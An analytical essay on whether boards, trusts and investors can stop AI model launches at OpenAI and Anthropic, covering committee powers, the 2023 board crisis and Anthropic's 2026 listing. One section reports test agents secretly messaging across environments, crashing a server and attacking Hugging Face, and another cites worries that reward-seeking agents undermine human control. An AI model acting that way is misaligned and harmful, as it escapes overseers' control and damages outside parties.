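In the calculation at the start of this section, a model that is harder to test has a lower *k*. If *k* were 0.125 instead of 0.25, the best testing time would rise from 6.4 weeks to 7.3, and the chance of a remaining fault would still double, from 4% to 8%. If *k* were 0.05, the formula would give a testing time of zero, because another week of testing would no longer save more than it cost. The formula gives zero only because it assumes that the lab will eventually launch the model. A lab whose tests have stopped working can also hold the model back until it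 has better ones.

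## Can a board or trust stop a launch?

OpenAI's managers seem to have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra themselves. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that they slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August, as the company's own framework required. But boards and trusts matter when managers want to launch and somebody else thinks they shouldn't.

There is no public record of a board or trust cancelling a launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has come closest, by formally asking for two delays.

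| Body | Formal power over a release | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | May halt it or demand safeguards | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays caused by its questions |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoints and can remove every director of the business | None known over a launch since the 2025 restructuring |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No published power; elects four of seven directors | None known over a launch |
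| Boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | The ordinary powers of a company board | None known over an AI launch |

### What OpenAI's committee may halt

OpenAI made a series of promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware because it could not easily have restructured in October 2025 over their objections. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with the company, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same terms.

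Under both, the committee may require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee can therefore be stricter than the Preparedness Framework. For example, it could hold back a model for flattering users, which the framework doesn't cover.

The committee already had this power. In a paper for the Paris AI summit eight months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had written that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. The attorneys general mainly made the power harder to take away. OpenAI must now notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority, though it doesn't need the state's permission. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

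The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over what the business does about safety and security. A right to approve launches is stronger than a right to halt them, because the committee can't halt the launch of a model it doesn't know about. If OpenAI needs the committee's approval, it has to tell the committee about the model first.

It is hard to tell which of these applies to an ordinary launch because OpenAI hasn't published the contract between the nonprofit and the business, which contains the details. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI also hasn't explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. An agent that can spend customers' money probably counts. A store for custom chatbots might not, and advertising almost certainly doesn't.

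The Preparedness Framework leaves each release to the chief executive or a delegate. It dates from six months before the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI hasn't updated it to include the terms the attorneys general negotiated. Together, the documents let Altman launch a model and let the committee stop him, but they don't make clear when he has to ask the committee first.

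### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation keeps its power over the commercial company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or let other shareholders vote on directors.

On safety and security, the commercial directors may consider only the mission. This is stricter than asking them to put the mission first, because they aren't supposed to consider shareholders' financial interests at all.

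Most of the people who would enforce this rule are also bound by it. Since the restructuring, two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, have joined both boards, and Paul Christiano has joined only the Foundation's. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit on both boards. The other two are Christiano and Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. If they wanted to remove a commercial director over a reckless launch, and a simple majority is enough, they would need four more votes, all from people who serve with that director on the commercial board.

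The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem with annual training for directors who serve on both boards, covering which duty applies when. The business's own compliance officer helps give the training. Directors may well benefit, but most of them probably understand the conflict already, and training doesn't remove it.

Some directors also have financial ties to companies that do business with OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Not For Private Gain adds that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

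Most of these interests give the director a reason to want OpenAI to grow, although none of this shows that a director has put money ahead of safety. The memorandum lets the commercial board decide which of its own members count as independent.

### How the committee has used its power

Kolter, a computer scientist, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. On many other occasions, he said, the committee's requests for more information before its final review had also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

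This is the best evidence that a board committee can affect a launch at an AI lab. Kolter was under oath, and OpenAI's records could have contradicted him. His answer also suggests the committee reviews at least some models before release, as it would if it had a real right of approval.

Two delays may be quite a lot. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, two years before Kolter testified. David Robinson, who later resigned from OpenAI, oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches in three and a half years, or about seven every two years. If both delays were to frontier launches, the committee formally delayed more than a quarter of them. But the delays may have been to smaller releases, and in his quoted testimony Kolter doesn't say which models the committee delayed, why, or whether the delays lasted days or months.

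The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for things they could easily accept. Nobody outside the company can tell which until the committee asks for a large sacrifice, such as missing a major conference or giving up a model altogether. OpenAI's board took a much more drastic step in 2023 when it removed Altman, and staff and investors got the decision reversed within days.

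The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the restructuring went through, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is roughly the kind of evidence Weissman said was missing, though a short delay that everyone accepts is a weak way to impose values.

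### Paul Christiano joins the board

Christiano left Anthropic's trust in 2024 to lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026 and sits on the Safety and Security Committee.

Christiano (2026) explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he joined because he thinks AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself, with each improvement helping to produce the next. He also worries that labs train their agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to undermine human control to get more of it. He put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. This implies a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he seems to expect the danger to grow, although he warns that the numbers are only a rough way of stating his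 beliefs.

Christiano doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to bring this risk down to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He described his decision as "not an endorsement or criticism" of the company's safety practices, and wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

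He attends the commercial board's meetings as an observer and has no vote. This matters less for launches themselves, because the power to halt a release belongs to the committee, where he is a full member. It matters more for decisions that shape launches well in advance, such as budgets and product plans. He can argue about those, but the voting directors can ignore him.

The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move, since it came during an uproar over safety and seven weeks before a deadline. The memorandum had given OpenAI a year to name a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Public relations may have been the motive, but Christiano has the same vote as any other director and would be a strange choice for a company that wanted a committee that rarely objected.

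### How good are the 2025 terms?

Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out grants. KPBS (2025) reported that Robert Bartlett, who teaches law and business at Stanford, expected the safety committee to have a "pretty active role". The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent".

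These judgements are compatible, because the professors assessed the terms and the critics assessed a year of behaviour. Even *Not For Private Gain*, in its November 2025 update, described OpenAI's first plan as one for a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. It still calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, but it is comparing the result with the original capped-profit structure.

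In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the terms. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, including the committee's power to halt releases, and presumed compliance on eight more because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found possible breaches of three: the duty to consider only the mission on safety questions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff, and the requirement that most commercial directors be independent. It called the rest uncertain, partly met or not yet due. Not For Private Gain is hostile to OpenAI, so its failure to identify a definite breach is mild evidence in the company's favour, but the review mostly shows how little outsiders can check.

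In its harshest section, the *Report Card* accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement and breaking up four safety teams. The first charge seems to have little bearing on launches, because the memorandum holds the company to the mission in its legal charter and adds a separate rule for safety decisions. The second is more serious because the committee relies on safety teams for almost everything it knows about a model.

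On paper, the committee can stop a launch without the agreement of Altman or the commercial board, so the professors are right about the terms on this point. The critics have a better case in doubting that directors with full-time jobs elsewhere will use this power against colleagues they work with all year.

### Anthropic's trust chooses directors, not launches

Anthropic gives its overseers a different kind of power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that only one of the five classes of shares listed in the company's prospectus was for sale.

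| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary investors | General matters, one vote per share |
| F | A company owned by the founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

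General matters include electing the other three directors, so between them the founders and the trust choose the whole board. Someone who buys shares on the stock market has no real say in who oversees launches.

No published document appears to give the trust a vote on a particular release. The prospectus describes a power over directors and, as Frazier noted, doesn't explicitly leave release decisions even to the board. The trustees receive briefings and can request an outside review, but neither amounts to a veto. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement and published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, mentions a right to advance notice of certain key board actions, which gives the trustees time to object but no power to refuse.

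To stop a launch, the trustees would first have to learn about it and then persuade the directors they had elected to overrule the chief executive. If those directors declined, the trust could replace them and hope that the new ones voted differently. It couldn't tell directors what to do, because they must use their own judgement and balance the mission against shareholders' interests. This process could work for a dispute that lasted months, but it would be poorly suited to stopping a launch that was only days away.

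Anthropic writes in its description of the trust that it wanted directors to have the right incentives "at key junctures", when the company's decisions could affect people far beyond it. So the trust may never have been meant to intervene in individual launches. Directors might still be more careful about every model because they know trustees can replace them, even if the trustees never step in. This influence would leave no public trace, so it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether it existed.

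The trust's majority on the board also depends on its seats being filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so Amodei could have released a model even if the board had split evenly over it. Filling the seat would restore the trust's majority. loops, who writes under a pseudonym, was describing the rules before the stock market listing and expected Anthropic to change them again.

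Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees together also have enough votes to overrule the trust. This protects the company from trustees who behave foolishly, but it also makes the trust's power depend partly on the people it is supposed to check. Employees might side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, since many joined because of the mission, but OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

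Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The choice of trustees partly supports this view. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" and stressed Bernanke's experience of how economies react to disruption. He would probably need help to judge the results of a safety test.

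The trustees could also object publicly in the trust's commentary at the end of the Public Benefit Report, which Anthropic (2026) plans to publish every year. Anthropic's reputation depends on being careful, so open criticism might influence the company more than a vote would. But the report would appear only once a year, and the criticism would probably come after the launch.

### Labs inside founder-controlled companies

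Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, xAI is part of SpaceX, and Meta develops its models in-house. None of these companies has a separate foundation or trust to guard a mission, and their founders hold shares with extra votes. Anthropic's founders have something similar, as Lichtenberg notes when comparing them with Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, but they share the choice of directors with the trust. At Meta, other shareholders couldn't outvote Zuckerberg whether he wanted to release a model or delay it for a year. Staff at these three companies who think a launch is unsafe have to persuade managers, with no mission board to appeal to if that fails. Google's reviewers were in that position before the launch of Bard.

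### Does news of trouble reach the overseers?

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a hard test for OpenAI's committee. No launch was involved, but the memorandum gives the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. The main events, as Not For Private Gain reconstructs them, gave managers several chances to tell it something:

- *May:* Staff noticed that agents in separate test environments were sending one another messages, but didn't see why it mattered.
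- *27 June:* Responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- *4 July:* The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests three days later.
- *Mid-July:* The agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

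OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee about any of this before the attack, but it has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. Even a prompt report might have changed little, because the directors would have read a description by the staff closest to the problem, who didn't think it was serious. The committee would have needed somebody of its own to ask why the agents were talking to each other.

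Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs staff to oversee the business, though it has hired people to give away money. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part that "ensures safety". That description is odd, because a committee of the nonprofit has the last word on safety.

The committee could probably fix this quickly. Under the memorandum, the business must provide, free of charge, the staff that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. A couple of full-time researchers who answered to Kolter would cost OpenAI almost nothing, but the researchers would still depend on other employees being willing to talk to them.

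Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on companies that have given "mission guardians" the power to override investors. There have been only three: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's. Ben & Jerry's has accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing its chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism. If that is true, Unilever got around the brand's mission board by removing an ally it relied on.

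### The letter from three dismissed researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The following week they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies, and published the letter. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

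Each of them answered a different accusation. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face breach, and wrote that he had followed OpenAI's policies as they stood while the company was still developing them. Balesni had been working with other labs on keeping models' reasoning readable to humans, and wrote that board members and senior executives knew about this. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She wrote that she had asked for the access to be removed, that the IT department had failed to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

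OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

The two sides disagree most about whether the policies were clear. OpenAI could settle part of the argument by publishing the rules that applied during the investigation. Until it does, outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right. A lab has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, especially secrets that could help somebody build a dangerous model. By her own account, Wang opened an email she shouldn't have seen. But a company that wanted to discourage awkward contact with outsiders could also cite mishandled secrets as its reason for a dismissal.

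The letter matters for the committee whoever is right. Balesni's account suggests that at least one safety researcher could talk to directors without going through the chief executive. If his former colleagues now think they could be fired for such contact, the committee will hear less from the people who notice problems first. It could tell staff exactly how to reach it and promise to protect those who do.

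The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened so far, and METR is part of the assessor pilot that OpenAI began in November.

### Auditors from outside

Outside auditors could tell the committee things that employees are afraid to. OpenAI and Anthropic are due to hire some by the end of December under the White House accord. An auditor who finds that a product team skipped its tests has much less to fear from the chief executive than an employee does, though the auditor's firm may worry about getting its contract renewed.

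How useful outside auditors are to a board will depend on who reads their reports. At OpenAI the natural reader is the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release based on their findings. The right reader is less obvious at Anthropic, because the trust can ask for an outside review but can act on the result only through the directors. At either company, if auditors reported first to the executives in charge of launches, the overseers would remain about as dependent on those executives as they are now.

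## Do investors' expectations tie a board's hands?

Auditors can warn directors that a launch is unsafe, and OpenAI's committee has the right to halt one, but refusing to launch can still be very expensive. A lab's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn, so they pay for its products long before customers do.

### From a product to a valuation

Suppose investors expect the lab that is building the travel assistant to earn revenue of $10 billion next year, including $2 billion from the assistant. (All the numbers in this example are made up.) They value the lab at

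*V* = *m* × *F*

where *F* is the revenue they forecast and *m* is the multiple they are willing to pay for it. If *m* is 10, the lab is worth $100 billion. Its staff own a fifth of the shares, and it plans to raise another $10 billion by selling new ones.

If the board halts the assistant, the forecast falls to $8 billion. Investors may also lower the multiple, because a board that has halted one product might halt another.

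| | Forecast revenue | Multiple | Valuation | Staff's shares | Part of the lab it must sell to raise $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant launches | $10 billion | 10 | $100 billion | $20 billion | 10% |
| The board halts it | $8 billion | 10 | $80 billion | $16 billion | 12.5% |
| Investors also expect more refusals | $8 billion | 8 | $64 billion | $12.8 billion | 15.6% |

In the last row, giving up $2 billion of revenue cuts the valuation by $36 billion. If the lab has 1,000 employees, they lose an average of $7.2 million each, and some of them will have accepted shares in place of a higher salary. The lab will also have signed contracts for chips and data centres years ahead, based on the same forecast, and halting the assistant reduces its income but not what it owes.

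A short delay usually costs far less than cancelling a product. Investors who want a return of 15% a year value money that arrives *t* years late at exp(−0.15*t*) of its original worth. For a six-week delay, the loss is about 1.7%, and only on the revenue that arrives late. The loss is larger if customers move to a rival and stay there.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a theory, which they call amoral drift, of how companies lose their social commitments under this kind of pressure. In their model, a bidder offers a high price for a "clean" company because it plans to make more money by running the company in a "dirty" way.

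Suppose a takeover bidder would skip safety tests and therefore offers $10 more per share than the current price. Someone with 100 shares might be willing to pay $100,000 to prevent this. But if those shares have only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, refusing the offer is worth 10 cents to the shareholder on average and costs $1,000. So even shareholders who care about safety sell. Directors who want to prevent the takeover may drop the tests themselves, and many directors already wrongly think the law requires them to maximise profit.

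*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against the wrong people. Both limited ordinary shareholders' power, though these shareholders posed little threat while the companies were private, and both gave shares to people they couldn't do without. The chapter calls this second group "superstakeholders", mainly employees and the big technology companies that supply computing power. A lab can keep running if an investment fund sells its shares, but it may not be able to if its researchers leave or its cloud supplier cuts it off.

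Labs could pay these people differently. The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, or raising money through bonds that the company needn't repay if it keeps to its mission. Neither would be easy. Someone would have to measure safety, and would then control other people's pay. Share awards typically pay out after about three years, while some dangers could take much longer to appear. Few investors want a bond that pays them nothing if the company keeps to its mission.

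The chapter's weakest assumption is that staff who own shares will put profit first. Some people join these labs because they worry about AI, and several have resigned over how their employers launch it. Shares give all staff who own them a reason to want a higher valuation, but how much they care about it depends on whom the lab has hired.

### What public benefit status protects

Defenders of the labs can reply that the labs' directors have unusually good legal protection. Delaware courts don't second-guess how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against purpose if they act carefully and have no conflict of interest. According to ABC News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer whether or not they trusted him to run the company. Public benefit status is meant to free directors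 from that obligation.

Founder control also guards against takeovers. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on general matters, so a bidder can't gain control by persuading thousands of small shareholders to sell. This answers Hart and Zingales's argument well, but it does little to answer the one in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, because engineers can resign whatever the company's legal status.

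The law also protects directors who are too lax about safety. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit and the mission, and they have little reason to sue over a launch that was profitable but unsafe. The chapter makes a similar point about Anthropic's trust, whose trustees answer in court to the company and its larger shareholders. Directors are free to favour the mission, but nobody with a right to sue is likely to force them to.

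Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the Harvard scholars who compared the two labs with Ben & Jerry's, worry instead that mission guardians have too much freedom. Their abstract, which LexBlog reproduces, describes the Ben & Jerry's experiment as a failure that harmed investors and achieved "the opposite of their mission". According to Governance Intelligence's summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), investors provide the capital but don't have the final say over how managers balance profit and purpose.

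Fried and Reiter describe who has the formal right to decide, and the *Harvard Law Review* describes who can make a decision too painful to carry out. Both can be right about the same company. OpenAI's directors had the formal right to make their decision but found it too painful to carry out.

### The share sale of November 2023

When the directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the fund Thrive Capital. The price valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier in the year. The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had produced most of that increase. Many employees had rarely had a chance to sell before.

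The dismissal put the sale in doubt. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, investors were pulling out of such purchases and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the directors. Their case would have been weak because the directors served a nonprofit.

Microsoft had much more leverage than the funds. It supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once said that the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Microsoft now offered jobs to all OpenAI employees, which made a threat to leave believable because they could follow Altman without going unemployed.

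In the end, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The superstakeholder theory predicts this outcome, although the chapter calls its account of the episode speculation.

Staff support for Altman was weaker than the number of signatures suggests. Once most employees had signed, the rest faced being left at a nearly empty company with worthless shares, whatever they thought of him. Toner said in 2024 that staff had been led to believe OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately.

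Money also doesn't explain why the directors had so few allies. Employees complained in their letter that the directors had never given written evidence for their accusations. Bloomberg reported that Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, was prepared to leave unless the directors gave him their reasons in writing. He had not spent years accumulating OpenAI shares that he might want to protect. Murati also demanded an explanation and didn't get one.

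The share sale and Microsoft's offer probably explain why the revolt was so fast and large, and the directors' silence explains why nearly everybody joined it. If the directors had published specific, documented complaints on the first day, some safety-minded staff might have defended them, and Microsoft might have found it awkward to insist on Altman's return, though the directors might still have lost. The episode doesn't show how investors would react if a board explained itself well, or what happens when a board halts a product, since these directors dismissed a chief executive and left the products alone.

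### Funding that depended on a new structure

Over the next two years, investors wrote their expectations into contracts. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't convert its business into an ordinary for-profit company within two years.

In March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank said that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. The directors could still refuse to restructure, but OpenAI could then lose half the investment.

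OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. Investors got ordinary shares, and their profits were no longer capped. This is the clearest case of investors changing a lab's governance, because they said what they wanted and OpenAI gave them much of it.

Investors didn't get everything in OpenAI's first plan, though. The nonprofit stayed in control, and SoftBank still went ahead with the full investment. Investors evidently cared more about the profit cap than about who appointed the directors. OpenAI's board was also dealing with attorneys general who could take it to court, which made it easier to tell investors that it couldn't agree to something.

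### Who owns OpenAI, and when it might list

Published figures for OpenAI's ownership differ because some refer to shares of profit and others to shares of the company. Before the restructuring, news reports often put Microsoft's stake at 49%, which referred to its share of the capped profits. Immediately afterwards, Microsoft held about 27% of the company and the OpenAI Foundation held 26%. OpenAI has raised more money since then, so both percentages have probably fallen. For example, if new investors receive 10% of the enlarged company and the Foundation buys no shares, the Foundation's stake falls from 26% to 23.4%.

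The Foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its stake, but its wealth does. The stake is worth about $200 billion, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the charity roughly $20 billion, far more than most foundations ever have. This gives the body that is supposed to restrain the business a strong financial interest in its growth. The Foundation can spend the money on good causes, which makes the conflict of interest easier to defend but doesn't reduce it.

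Altman confirmed on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year, because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). While OpenAI stays private, its directors don't face a daily share price, but investors can still put pressure on them, as they did on the previous board in 2023, when the company was also private.

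### Anthropic before its listing

The same day, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Within a week, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before selling shares to the public.

Some prospective investors had begun to doubt that Anthropic was still the leading supplier of AI to businesses. Astra accounted for about 13% of the corporate AI spending tracked by Ramp, an expenses platform, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

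This is good evidence that a listing can turn a rival's launch into pressure for another launch, but it doesn't show that Anthropic gave in to the pressure at the expense of safety. One of Reuters' sources said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Some investors weren't worried about Astra because they expected the lead to change hands with each new generation of models.

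Anthropic had to roughly triple its revenue to meet its forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Its annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to a Fortune report on the company's filing of 2 November. Revenue grew about 47% from the previous quarter, a slower rate than before, and the company had an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit in the second quarter. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which looks healthier because adjusted figures leave out some costs.

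In the filing, Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion covers only computing. The full $895 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, or less than five at the rate forecast for 2028. Anthropic can therefore meet its commitments comfortably only if its revenue grows roughly as forecast, and the forecast assumes that the company will keep launching models people want to buy.

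These commitments don't force the board to approve any particular model. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand before the listing, so it could afford to delay a launch by months. A long series of refusals would be harder to afford, because the payments would continue while customers went elsewhere.

### The first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, at $83 a share (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The shares opened at $111.50 and briefly reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

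Employees could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to Dina (2026), *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. This could weaken or strengthen their influence over a future board. Employees who have sold some shares and put the money elsewhere have less to lose if a product is cancelled, but they can also now see, every minute, how a decision has affected the value of the shares they kept.

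Five days later the shares fell below $83, though several analysts remained positive, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives that week's low as $73.85. At that price, the company had lost about $650 billion in market value since the opening trade, in little more than a week.

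The fall below $83 came on the day Mills reported that employees at both labs feared their best unreleased models were too dangerous to sell. *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026), a market commentary from 24/7 Wall St., explained that this is a problem for investors because a model held back for safety earns no revenue. But technology shares had been falling generally, so it is hard to know whether Mills's report contributed much to the fall.

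### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned people who bought its shares that it isn't an ordinary company. The cover of its prospectus sets out the directors' duty to the mission and the trust's role in choosing them. It also describes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which Nasdaq allows to skip some of its governance rules. Mowshowitz heads one part of his commentary on the filing "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", but he thinks the company plays down how much it would pay for safety.

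Such warnings in the prospectus mainly help against shareholders who lose money and say the company misled them. If shareholders instead accuse directors of breaching their duties by sacrificing profit, the directors' protection comes mainly from the company's public benefit status and charter, which would apply even if the prospectus contained fewer warnings.

The warnings may still give directors a little more freedom. Investors who couldn't accept a delayed model had a reason to stay away, and those who bought at $83 presumably took the risk into account. But shares change hands constantly, and later buyers may care only about the next quarter's results. A warning also doesn't commit the company to anything. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, ABC News notes, and critics have since accused it of abandoning the motto.

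In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. A public prospectus would help a cautious director more than another warning to shareholders, because people outside the company could use it to hold the board accountable.

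There is little precedent, because the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

### A delay and a rising share price

A small version of that test came on 30 November, eleven days after the listing, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him describing six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may extend the delay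 if it isn't satisfied in January.

The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They closed at $106.45, up roughly 16% on the day.

The rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution. The shares had already recovered about 24% from the previous week's low before Amodei's announcement, and AiSeek cites a CNBC report that they had gained more than 10% in the session before it. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, puts the rise over the whole week at 34%. When a share price moves that much, a 7% gain could have many causes. Rumours also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and some investors may have bought because they thought the company's technology was more powerful than they had realised.

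In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but Amodei's own words are about training. No customers are waiting for a model that Anthropic hasn't trained, so investors had less to lose than if the company had withheld a finished product.

Still, the reaction counts against the idea that investors will punish any delay. The discounting formula suggests that a six-week delay should cost a company no more than 1.7% of its value, unless customers leave for good. The delay would make up for that loss if it cut the chance of an accident that destroyed the company by about two percentage points, say from 5% to 3%. Investors who reasoned this way would have a selfish reason to welcome the delay.

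### Customers and staff who reward caution

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also describes how he thinks caution benefits a company. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers.

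If he is right, some of the superstakeholders push labs toward caution, the opposite of what the *Harvard Law Review* warns of. A lab that depends on scarce researchers can lose them by being reckless as well as by running short of money. But he is a chief executive describing his own company, and he gives no figures for how many people chose Anthropic for this reason.

GPT-6 Astra provides some evidence that customers tolerate caution. OpenAI delayed the model in August to do more safety tests, and within weeks of its release it was ahead of Claude Fable in Ramp's figures. Customers probably chose it because it was good, and the delay does not appear to have put them off.

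Anthropic's latest promises suggest how far a lab will go when its rivals don't have to do the same. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any company can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try this alone, but with a 14-day wait.
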